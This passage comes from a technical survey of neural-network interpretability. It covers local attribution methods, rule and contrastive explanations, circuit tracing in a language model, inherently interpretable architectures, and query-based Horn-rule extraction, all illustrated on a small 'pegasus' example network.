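The coefficients of g are the explanation. For images, the method greys out patches instead of removing words. In 2016, explaining one prediction took under 3 seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees and about 10 minutes for Google's Inception image network.

The two-input network shows how much σ affects the scores. Its variants are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0. If each removed input divides a variant's weight by four, the fit gives each input a score of 0.2. With equal weights the scores rise to 0.5, and as the neighbourhood shrinks they approach 0, the value of the gradient. LIME's scores thus depend on how "local" is defined, which the network does not determine.

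Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that removes this freedom. If k of M features are present in a variant, its weight should be

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With this weighting and no limit on the number of features, the linear fit returns exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the fitted model to match the network at those two points. LIME's own weighting has no such constraint. In the example with quarter weights, g gives 1.04 at (1, 1), where the network's output is 1.

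Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tone of the whole image, so no selection of patches can explain it. If the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will be faithful, though a user can measure the fit on the sampled variants. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds sources of uncertainty in the fitting process that users should not overlook.

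### Rules for one prediction

A *sufficient reason* is a set of the input's feature values that fixes the output whatever values the remaining features take. Dropping any value from the set would break this guarantee. Unlike a score, a sufficient reason shows whether a feature would still matter if the others changed.

The pegasus network accepts the empty description, and "horse absent" is a sufficient reason for this prediction. Without *horse*, the score is at least 0.5, even if *wings* is present and *pegasus* is not. "Wings absent" is also a sufficient reason, so one prediction can have several equally good explanations. A sufficient reason for rejecting "horse, wings" needs three values: *horse* present, *wings* present and *pegasus* absent. If any one of them is left free, some description that fits the other two gets a score of 0.5 and is accepted. Only *barn* is irrelevant. "Horse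 absent" covers 8 of the 16 assignments and the reason for rejecting "horse, wings" covers 2, so both are semi-local.

Verifying a sufficient reason is easy here because the sign of each weight shows which value of a free input moves the output furthest toward a different prediction. In a deep network, an input may raise or lower the output depending on the other inputs, and a naive check must try all 2ᵐ settings of m free inputs.

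Anchors accept a high probability in place of certainty. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, defines the *precision* of a rule r as the probability that the network's output stays the same when inputs vary but still satisfy r:

precision(r) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies r)

The inputs z come from a chosen distribution. Computing precision exactly is infeasible, so the algorithm estimates it from samples and uses statistical bounds to decide when one condition is better than the others. The early version looks for the shortest rule with high precision. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the method as returning the rule with the greatest *coverage* (the one that applies to the most inputs) among those that very probably reach the required precision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats Anchors as a boundary case in its taxonomy of attribution methods because they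 do not assign scores to features.

The choice of distribution can change the rule. If all 16 assignments are equally likely, "horse and wings" predicts rejection with only 50% precision, and the rule must include the absence of *pegasus*. But if only 2% of the sampled winged horses have *pegasus*, "horse and wings" is 98% precise. At a threshold of 95%, the method would return this shorter rule, and a reader would conclude that the network rejects winged horses in general.

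*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) criticises anchors for sampling from an artificial distribution around the input and for using a heuristic search that may miss the minimal rule. It proposes rules based on the distribution of the real data. This makes the probability more meaningful, but it would not help here if *pegasus* is also rare in the real data.

*Contrastive explanations* add what is missing from the input. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrow the idea from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The symptoms present are *pertinent positives*, a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself for the same classification. The absent ones are *pertinent negatives*, a minimal set of features whose addition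 would change it. To find the negatives, the method searches for an addition δ to the input x that minimises

c·loss(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The loss is low when the network no longer gives the original class. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. In the last term, AE is a separate network trained to reconstruct realistic inputs, so that term is large if x + δ looks unnatural. A similar search over parts of the input finds the pertinent positives. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5.

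For "horse, wings", the method would find both present features as positives and *pegasus* as the negative, the same three values as the sufficient reason. It does worse on "horse, wings, pegasus". The network accepts even an empty description, so the minimal positive part is empty. Adding *barn*, the only absent feature, doesn't change the output, so there is no negative either. The sufficient reason, "pegasus present", is informative here because it has to guarantee the output whatever else is present, while a pertinent positive only has to produce it when everything else is absent.

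### Explaining a prediction by its training examples

*Influence functions* trace a prediction back to the data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this technique from statistics to estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted for more or less, without retraining the network. Let θ be the trained weights, L the training loss and H the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, averaged over the training set. Giving example i slightly more weight ε changes the trained weights at the rate

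dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss for the prediction under study. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines the sign so that a positive score means removing the example would probably lower the network's confidence in the prediction, and a negative score means its removal would raise that confidence.

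If the pneumonia model assigned a low risk to an asthma patient, the most influential training examples would probably include earlier asthma patients who survived. A doctor might recognise that those patients had received intensive treatment, which a score for the feature "asthma" would not show. But this method requires access to the training data, and the doctor would have to notice what the examples have in common.

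The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, which deep networks do not have. Koh and Liang report that the approximation can still be informative when this assumption fails. They use it to find errors in data sets and to construct training-set attacks, in which imperceptible changes to training images alter the network's predictions.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

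Attribution graphs show the intermediate steps between a prompt and an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

1. *Replace the neurons.* A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a *cross-layer transcoder*, an additional network that reproduces the output of the model's neurons from features, only a few of which are active at a time.
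2. *Fix the prompt.* They run the model on one prompt and hold its attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, at the values they take there. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's, they add an error term. The result reproduces the model's output on this prompt exactly.
3. *Draw the graph.* The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the change in t's input per unit of s.
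4. *Simplify.* Pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the researchers group related features by hand.

An edge is a gradient multiplied by an input. This causes no saturation problem between features, because step 2 makes their direct effects on each other linear, and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. However, the method relies heavily on the error terms. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model matched the model's next-token prediction only half the time on prompts that excluded easy cases.

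*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to the answer.

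Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested its account on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". The later swaps with the Jacobian lens, such as "ant" for "spider", had similar effects, so this kind of intermediate step also occurs with other prompts.

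Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic has since released a library that builds the graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so other researchers can now look for failures as well.

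One known gap is that a graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by directing attention, which the method holds fixed. A weak connection in the graph, like a zero gradient, does not prove that a word was unimportant.

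## Changing a network so that it can be interpreted

Passive methods interpret a trained network without changing it, and many of their results are only approximations. Active methods change the network's training or design to make it easier to interpret. Ideally, the explanation is part of the calculation that produces the output, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards.

### The case for built-in explanations

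Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known argument for working this way. She holds that an explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that always gave the black box's output could replace it. Any explanation that people need alongside a black box is therefore wrong for some inputs. If it is wrong for 10% of inputs and users cannot tell which, they cannot trust the explanation, and so they have no good reason to trust the black box.

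By Rudin's reasoning, exact rule lists, such as those Lal and Mithal extract from small networks, do not refute this. Such a list makes the network unnecessary, and a list of 12,802 rules would hardly be interpretable itself.

She also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two factors could produce the same result.

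The same can happen with the pegasus network. Suppose that in some data set *barn* is present in exactly those winged horses that lack *pegasus*. The surrogate "reject if barn" then has 100% fidelity on that data, even though the network gives *barn* a weight of 0. This objection applies mainly to surrogates, which only copy outputs. Researchers who suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku intervened in the model's own calculation, so they had direct evidence of how it reached its answer.

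Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same because both highlight the dog's edges. A reader who saw only the map for the correct label might think it explained the prediction.

An interpretable model also makes it easier to see what the model ignores. COMPAS, which is opaque, does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, for example. Judges have to account for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

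Rudin calls it a myth that only opaque models predict well, at least for data with meaningful features. A finite data set usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models the *Rashomon set*, and if the set is large and varied, it probably includes an interpretable model. She points to a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin concedes that finding an accurate interpretable model can be a hard computational problem. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

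The three-rule list is not a neural network. For tasks such as image recognition, where networks are much better than older methods, Rudin recommends building interpretability into the network. The methods below do this to different degrees and cover every scope from local to global.

| Method | What changes | What people can read | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree regularisation | Training | A small decision tree that imitates the network | Global |
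| Regional tree regularisation | Training | A small tree for each of several regions | Semi-local |
| "One filter, one concept" | Training, with a mask on hidden units | What a hidden unit responds to | Global |
| ExpO | Training | Attributions for one input | Local |
| Prototype layer | Architecture | Typical examples that the network compares with the input | Global, with a local explanation for each input |
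| Concept bottleneck | Architecture | The values of named concepts | Local for the values, global for the step from concepts to label |
| Truth-table network | Architecture | Exact rules | Global |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Training | Small circuits for particular tasks | Semi-local |

### Training a network to be easier to explain

*Tree regularisation*, which Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Beyond Sparsity*, adds to the training loss a penalty Ω for networks that only a complicated decision tree can imitate. Training then minimises

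λΩ(W) + Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ)

where W stands for all the network's weights, yₙ is the true label of example n, ŷₙ is the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The calculation of Ω has three steps:

1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and record its yes-or-no outputs.
2. Fit a decision tree to these outputs, ignoring the true labels, and prune it.
3. Count the tests that each input passes through in the tree. The average count is Ω(W).

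For the pegasus network, a tree can test *pegasus* first and accept if it is present. If it is absent, the tree tests *horse* and accepts if that is absent. It tests *wings* only if *horse* is present. Of the 16 assignments, 8 need one test, 4 need two and 4 need three, so the average is 28/16, or 1.75. A tree for a network that accepted exactly the descriptions with an even number of properties would need all four tests every time, so that network's penalty would be more than twice as large, even if its weights were smaller.

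Wu and colleagues chose the average path length because it is the number of tests a person must carry out to work through a typical prediction. Counting all the nodes in the tree would penalise a tree that handles most inputs quickly but needs longer paths for a few unusual ones.

This penalty creates a technical problem. Training works by following the slope of the quantity to be minimised, but a decision tree changes in jumps as the weights change, so Ω has no usable slope. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. Its estimate Ω̂ changes smoothly and takes the place of Ω. The second network learns by minimising

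Σ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ))²

plus a small penalty on its own weights. Each Wⱼ is a complete set of weights for the main network, for which the researchers have fitted a tree and measured the true path length. Most of these sets come from successive stages of the main network's training. Early on there are too few, so the researchers add random weights and weights from fresh training runs. Later they drop old examples, which no longer resemble the current network. In a speech-recognition task, this added only about 4% to the average training time, because they updated the estimator just once every 25 passes through the data.

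One experiment used artificial sequences with 14 true-or-false features, 7 of them noise. The correct label was "yes" only when the first feature was on and a hidden process, which the network could not observe directly, was in a particular state. With a strong penalty, the resulting tree had three tests: the first feature on, the fourth on and the fifth off. The last two are clues to the hidden state, because in that state the fourth feature is on half the time and the fifth is never on. Seven of ten training runs from random starting points produced trees with exactly the same structure.

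The medical tests included records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. A specialist found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because it relied on measurements of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with organ failure. These predictions prompted hypotheses about variables missing from the data. A doctor might have discovered the asthma problem in the pneumonia model in the same way.

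The tree is still a surrogate because the network makes the predictions. Fidelity ranged from 81% to 93% across the tasks and was lowest for deaths in hospital, where the specialist had found the odd pattern. Without further checks, he could not be sure the pattern came from the network. Tree regularisation makes a good surrogate easier to find, but Rudin's objection to surrogates still applies. Wu and colleagues keep the network because decision trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate.

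Sometimes no small tree fits the whole network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) divides the inputs into predefined regions that make sense to people, and encourages the network to resemble a small tree in each. If the regions for the pegasus network were "pegasus present" and "pegasus absent", the tree for the first region would need no tests, and the tree for the second would need to test only *horse* and *wings*.

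The *"one filter, one concept"* loss makes hidden units easier to interpret. It applies to convolutional networks, in which a *filter* scans an image for a pattern and produces an n-by-n map of where it responds. In later layers, one filter often responds to several things, such as heads and feet. Zhang and colleagues describe how the method discourages this:

- *Templates.* The researchers define n² ideal maps, each with a single peak at a different position, and one negative map for images in which the pattern is absent. A 10-by-10 map has 100 possible peaks.
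- *Mask.* When the network processes an image, it finds the strongest point in the filter's map and multiplies the map by the template with its peak there. This weakens responses elsewhere.
- *Loss.* Training rewards high mutual information between the filter's maps and the templates, meaning that a map should leave little doubt about which template it matches. The filter then tends either to respond in one place or to stay inactive.

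A filter that responds to both heads and feet produces two peaks and matches no template well. After this training, filters had clearer meanings, and some responded specifically to animals' heads. Network Dissection relies on the assumption that single units represent single concepts, which this loss makes more likely to hold. The loss does not provide a name for the concept, though, so a person still has to look at the images that activate the filter. The templates also suit compact objects better than textures such as fur, which can cover much of an image.

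During training, *ExpO* penalises local attributions that are unfaithful to the network or unstable. Attributions for the two-input network y = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) have both faults. If LIME multiplies a sample's weight by 1/4 for each missing input, its linear fit around (1, 1) gives 0.84 when one input is missing and 0.64 when both are, while the network gives 1 and 0. The gradient is unstable because it drops from 1 to 0 as x₁ + x₂ passes 1.

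A penalty on these faults would push the network towards a function such as (x₁ + x₂)/2. A linear model fits that function exactly, and each input gets a score of 0.5 however wide the neighbourhood is. But the new network outputs 0.5 when only one input is present, whereas the old one output 1. If one input really is enough for an output of 1, the new network is easier to explain but less accurate.

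Zhang and colleagues also describe DAPr, which trains a network to produce attributions that resemble prior estimates of each feature's importance. Experts can use it to build in what they know, but a match between the attributions and their estimates is then not independent evidence that the estimates were right.

### Building readable parts into the network

Changes to the architecture can go further, because they make the output depend directly on parts that people can inspect. A *prototype layer* compares an input with typical examples that the network has learned. An early network of this kind compresses each image into a short code and classifies the image by how close its code is to the prototypes' codes. Training requires each prototype to resemble at least one training image, which keeps the prototypes realistic, and each training image to resemble at least one prototype, so that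 the prototypes cover the data.

*ProtoPNet*, which Rudin developed with Chen, Li and others, compares parts of images instead. To classify a bird, it searches the photograph for the part most similar to each prototype and computes a score for each species:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Here s₁ is the similarity between the first prototype and the part of the image that best matches it, and w₁ is that prototype's weight. In Rudin's example, the network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat, feathers, and abdomen and leg resemble parts of sparrows in the training images. Heat maps show where each match is. A saliency map might also highlight the head, but the prototype shows what the network compared it with.

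The network uses the same prototypes for every image, so together they explain globally what it compares images with, while the matches for one image explain that prediction. Rudin stresses that the network actually computes its predictions from these comparisons. But the similarity scores still come from ordinary hidden layers, and the network may score two image parts as similar when a person would not.

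A *concept bottleneck* replaces learned examples with concepts that people named in advance. One part of the network predicts the concepts from the input, and another part predicts the label from the concepts alone. Training therefore usually needs examples labelled with the concepts as well as the final answer. Wan and colleagues list concept bottlenecks among the techniques for explaining visual recognition.

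The pegasus network can serve as the second part of such a system. Suppose an image network looks at a photograph of a winged horse and outputs 0.9 for *horse*, 0.3 for *wings* and 0.1 for *pegasus*, because the animal's wings are folded. The score is

1.5 − 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4

and the system accepts the image. A person who checks the concepts can see that the value for *wings* is too low and change it to 1. The score becomes

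1.5 − 0.9 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.3

and the system rejects the image. Such a change is called an *intervention*. It corrects the prediction without retraining and shows that the mistake came from the image network, because the rule that leads from concepts to label worked as intended. With an ordinary network, the person would see only the wrong answer.

The system is transparent only from the concepts onwards. The step from pixels to "wings: 0.3" is as hard to follow as in any other network. The value may also carry information besides the presence of wings, a problem known as concept leakage.

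*Truth-table networks* make the whole path from input to output readable, provided the inputs are meaningful. Each filter has so few inputs that a computer can test every combination. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023), filters have at most nine inputs, and each input and output is either 0 or 1. A filter can contain several layers with ordinary weights, but its behaviour still fits in a table of at most 2⁹ = 512 rows, which a standard algorithm turns into the shortest equivalent logical formula.

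One of their examples is a filter with four inputs, x₀ to x₃, and therefore 16 rows. The output is 1 in only one row, where x₃ is 1 and the others are 0, so the formula is

not x₀ and not x₁ and not x₂ and x₃

The filter moves along a list of five facts about a person: male, went to university, married, born in the US, born in the UK. It covers the first four facts and then the last four, which gives two rules:

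- born in the US, not male, did not go to university and not married
- born in the UK, did not go to university, not married and not born in the US

In the second rule, the last condition is unnecessary because nobody is born in both countries. Benamira and colleagues mark rows with such impossible combinations as "don't care", so the algorithm can drop the condition without changing the output for any real person. In the complete network, each rule that applies adds or subtracts points, and for a yes-or-no question the answer is "yes" if the total is positive.

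These rules give exactly the same output as the network. KT's search can become unmanageable because KT has to work with any network it is given, whereas this design guarantees that no table is too large. In tests on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, extracting the rules took 7 to 17 seconds.

One version of the census model had only four rules and was right 83.6% of the time. One rule subtracted a point from people born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua. Benamira and colleagues note that such a model would probably perform poorly in South America, which a reader can see from the rules without any data from there. They then edited the rules by hand and added a new one, which raised the accuracy to 84.6%.

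An exact list of rules can still be long. A more accurate version for the same task had 288 rules, and one for a genetic data set with 20,530 features had 1,064, far too many for a person to work through. Benamira and colleagues could shorten the lists by deleting filters that nearly duplicate others, but this can change some predictions. They acknowledge that a simpler, non-neural method balanced accuracy and complexity better on the census data, although it could not handle the genetic data.

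### Language models with fewer connections

Researchers have applied both approaches to language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) puts a layer of named concepts inside a language model. A user can read the concepts' values or change them to influence the text the model produces. The method still requires somebody to choose the concepts.

*Weight-sparse transformers*, which OpenAI introduced in November 2025, do not need a list of concepts. The transformer is the standard architecture for language models. In an ordinary, dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit depends at least slightly on many others. OpenAI's researchers force most of the weights to zero during training. A weight of zero means no connection, just as the pegasus network's weight of 0 on *barn* removes *barn* from every rule. This leaves few enough connections that a person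 has a realistic chance of tracing them.

To measure the benefit, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares the *circuits* that sparse and dense models use for simple tasks. A circuit is the small part of a model that can still do a task after researchers remove the rest. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. However, each circuit explains only one kind of simple task.

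Some of the remaining weights may have a meaning of their own. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests this on a sparse model trained on computer code and on two models, one sparse and one dense, trained on simple stories. It also tests Pythia-70m, a small dense language model, for comparison. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed the study's interpretability checks, far more than in the dense models. The study also counts zero weights as interpretable, which makes the overall share large by design, so the result for non-zero weights is more informative.

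A different way of training does not directly help a company understand a model it already uses. The OpenAI researchers therefore also trained sparse models together with *bridges*, linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. Training requires text predictions to stay good when some layers come from one model and some from the other. The method is passive for the dense model, because only the sparse model and the bridges are trained. An explanation found in the sparse model holds for the dense one only as far as the bridges translate accurately.

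## How rules can be learned by querying a network

Many of the methods above need the network's weights, its training data or control over its training, but query-based rule extraction only needs to run the trained network on chosen inputs. An algorithm, the *learner*, repeatedly picks an input and records the output, and uses these results to build a set of if-then rules that should match the network on every input.

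An auditor can apply query-based extraction to a network that a company offers only as an online service. It also works regardless of the network's architecture, whereas KT and NN2Rules work well only with certain kinds of hidden unit. However, it still needs inputs that people can read as true or false.

The learner also chooses its own inputs, so it can test combinations that never occurred in training, such as a winged horse without *pegasus*. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main advantages of the approach. By contrast, Lal and Mithal's pruned lists depended on the training records and were least faithful where the network erred.

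The result is a set of *Horn rules*, from which a computer can draw conclusions quickly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether "horse, wings, barn → pegasus" follows from an extracted rule set. The computer marks *horse*, *wings* and *barn* as true, marks the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all marked, and repeats this until nothing changes. If this marks *pegasus* or produces a contradiction, the rule follows. The number of rounds is never much larger than the number of variables, whereas nobody knows a method that is always fast for logical formulas in general.

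Finally, the learner is mathematically guaranteed to find a set of Horn rules equivalent to the network after a manageable number of queries, provided that such a set exists and that something can tell the learner when its rules are wrong. Both conditions are hard to meet with a real network.

### Membership and equivalence queries

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied what a learner can find out from different types of question. In the *exact learning model*, the learner tries to identify an unknown target with the help of a teacher. It may use two types of query:

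- A *membership query* presents one example, and the teacher replies whether it belongs to the target.
- An *equivalence query* presents a complete hypothesis. The teacher replies "yes" if it matches the target everywhere, and otherwise supplies a *counterexample*, an example that the hypothesis classifies wrongly.

Angluin illustrates membership and equivalence queries with poker. The target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. In a membership query, the learner presents two hands and asks whether the first one wins. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could refute this with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

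The learner succeeds only if its final hypothesis is exactly equivalent to the target, and it must succeed whichever counterexamples the teacher picks. In rule extraction, the target is the set of assignments that the network accepts, and running the network on an assignment answers a membership query.

Membership queries alone would be too slow, as Ozaki (2021) proves in *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies*. The proof uses n pairs of variables and one further variable, M. Every possible target contains the rule that both members of any pair together imply M. Each target also has a secret rule, in which one particular choice of a variable from every pair implies M, so there are 2ⁿ possible secret rules. Any membership query, which here asks whether a given rule holds, has the same answer for all the targets except at most one. In the worst case, each query eliminates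 only one secret rule, so 20 pairs already require about a million queries. One equivalence query is enough, because the learner can submit the shared rules alone and the counterexample has to reveal the secret rule.

### Why Horn rules suit a learner

The conditions of a Horn rule are all unnegated variables, and its conclusion is a single variable or "false". For example, "Horse, wings → pegasus" is a Horn rule, and an assignment violates it if *horse* and *wings* are true and *pegasus* is not. If a rule's conclusion is "false", its conditions cannot all be true. "Horse → wings or barn" is not a Horn rule, because its conclusion joins two variables with "or".

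Assignments that satisfy a set of Horn rules have a useful property. Write each assignment as the set of its true variables, and let x ∩ y contain the variables that are true in both x and y. If x and y satisfy the rules, so does x ∩ y. To see why, take any rule and consider two cases:

- Some condition of the rule is missing from x ∩ y. Then the rule does not apply, and x ∩ y satisfies it.
- All the conditions are in x ∩ y. Then they are all in x and all in y. Since both satisfy the rule, both contain its conclusion, and so does x ∩ y. (If the conclusion is "false", this case cannot arise, because x would already have violated the rule.)

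For example, the pegasus network accepts {horse, wings, pegasus} and {horse, barn}, and it also accepts their intersection, {horse}. The rule "horse → wings or barn" lacks this property, because {horse, wings} and {horse, barn} satisfy the rule but their intersection, {horse}, does not. Conversely, any set of assignments that is closed under intersection can be described by some set of Horn rules, as Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018) note in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*.

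This lets the learner discard irrelevant conditions. Suppose x violates a target rule and another assignment s contains all of that rule's conditions. Then x ∩ s still contains the conditions and lacks the conclusion, so it also violates the rule, usually with fewer true variables. For example, intersecting {horse, wings, barn} with {horse, wings} removes *barn* and leaves a smaller assignment that the network also rejects. If an intersection violates a rule, at least one of the original assignments violates it too.

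### The algorithm of 1992

In *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses*, Angluin, Frazier and Pitt (1992) turn this into an algorithm that can learn any set of Horn rules. They first explain why two simpler ideas fail.

One approach is to turn each rejected assignment directly into a rule, with all its true variables as conditions. Such a rule can be correct but far too weak. For example, if the target is the single rule "a → false" and there are 20 irrelevant variables, a teacher can return *a* together with ten of them, then with a different ten, and so on. None of the learner's rules covers the next counterexample, so the learner may need 184,756 counterexamples.

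The other idea is to shorten each counterexample by switching off its true variables one at a time, keeping a change whenever the target still rejects the result. The learner can then get stuck in a loop. Suppose the target has the rules "b, c → d" and "b → a", and the counterexample is {a, b, c}, which violates only the first. Switching off *a* gives {b, c}, which is still rejected. The variable *b* has to stay on, because the target accepts {c}. Switching off *c* gives {b}, which is rejected for violating the second rule. The learner ends up with "b → a" and nothing about "b, c → d". If the teacher returns {a, b, c} again, the learner repeats the same steps.

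Their solution is to shorten assignments only by intersecting them with new counterexamples. The learner keeps an ordered list of rejected assignments. It compares each new rejected assignment with the entries in order and replaces the first entry for which the intersection is smaller than the entry and still rejected by the target. If there is no such entry, it adds the new assignment to the end of the list. Changing only the first suitable entry ensures that no two entries ever violate the same target rule.

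If the target has m rules and n variables, the list never has more than m entries, and each entry can shrink at most n times. The learner therefore receives at most m(n + 1) rejected assignments as counterexamples. Each leads to at most m membership queries, so these counterexamples lead to at most m²(n + 1) membership queries in total.

The learner must also find the conclusions of its rules. HORN1, the faster of the two versions that Angluin and colleagues give, starts each new rule with the conclusion "false" and corrects it using counterexamples that the target accepts. For m rules over n variables, there are at most mn such counterexamples, so HORN1 needs on the order of mn equivalence queries and m²n membership queries. For 20 rules over 100 variables, it needs at most 4,021 equivalence queries and 40,400 membership queries, compared with about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

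A run of HORN1 on the pegasus network could go as follows. The teacher returns the rejected assignment {horse, wings, barn}, and the learner proposes "horse, wings, barn → false". The teacher replies that the network accepts all four properties together, so the learner changes the conclusion to *pegasus*. The next counterexample is {horse, wings}. After one membership query, HORN1 moves *barn* from the conditions to the conclusion as a new candidate. A last counterexample, {horse, wings, pegasus}, rules out *barn* as a conclusion. The teacher then answers "yes", and the run ends after five equivalence queries and one membership query.

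The learner needs both kinds of query. Angluin and colleagues cite proofs that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all sets of Horn rules with only one. The rules also cannot be much more general. If each rule may have two alternative conclusions, as in "horse → wings or barn", learning them is as hard as learning rules with any number of alternative conclusions, and cryptographic results suggest that membership queries would not help with that.

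### LRN and partial assignments

Frazier and Pitt (1993), in *Learning from Entailment*, changed the examples to statements that do or do not follow from the target, so a membership query directly tests whether a given rule holds. They proved that Horn rule sets are efficiently learnable in this setting too. Persia and Ozaki use a version of their algorithm, LRN, to extract rules from networks.

A network takes descriptions as input, not rules, so it cannot process a question such as "Does horse, wings → pegasus hold?" Persia and Ozaki's version, LRN\*, translates the question into a partial assignment, in which each variable is true, false or unknown. A partial assignment satisfies a rule set if at least one way of filling in the unknowns satisfies it. To test the rule "horse, wings → pegasus", the learner sets *horse* and *wings* to true, *pegasus* to false and *barn* to unknown. If the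 network rejects this assignment, no value of *barn* can make it satisfy the rule set, so the rule holds. With complete assignments, the learner would have to try every setting of the remaining variables.

Partial assignments are also useful in practice because real records often have gaps. If nobody measured a patient's iron level, the variables for it are unknown, and the record is still a valid input.

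LRN\* works through these steps:

1. Start with an empty list S and an empty rule set h. S will hold rejected assignments, each as the set of its true variables.
2. Submit h as an equivalence query. If the answer is "yes", return h and stop. Otherwise, call the counterexample I.
3. Look through S for the first entry Iᵢ for which Iᵢ ∩ I is smaller than Iᵢ and the network rejects Iᵢ ∩ I. The second condition takes a membership query.
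4. If there is such an entry, replace it with Iᵢ ∩ I. If there is none, add I to the end of S.
5. Discard h and rebuild it from S. The true variables of each entry become the conditions of a rule, and a subroutine called RHS (for "right-hand side") finds the conclusions. It tries "false" and every variable that is not already a condition, using one membership query for each, and keeps those for which the rule holds.
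6. Go back to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 are the same as in the 1992 list procedure. In step 5, however, the learner checks each conclusion before proposing it, instead of waiting for a counterexample to correct it. As long as the network's answers are consistent, h accepts every assignment that the network accepts, so every counterexample is an assignment that the network rejects.

That consistency is an assumption. In Persia and Ozaki's work, "unknown" is a third input value, and the network learns how to treat it from training examples. Training encourages the network to accept a partial assignment exactly when it accepts some way of completing it, but does not guarantee this. If the network makes a mistake on a partial assignment, RHS can add a false rule or leave out a true one.

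### A complete run on the pegasus network

The pegasus network rejects only descriptions that include *horse* and *wings* but not *pegasus*. It takes complete descriptions as input, so we assume that it accepts a partial assignment if it accepts at least one completion. This means treating an unknown *pegasus* as present and an unknown *horse* or *wings* as absent. We also assume that the teacher answering the equivalence queries has access to the network's rule.

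| Query | What the learner submits | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence 1 | No rules (accept everything) | Counterexample {horse, wings, barn} | S is empty, so the learner adds it |
| Membership 1 | *horse*, *wings*, *barn* true; *pegasus* false | Reject | "horse, wings, barn → pegasus" holds |
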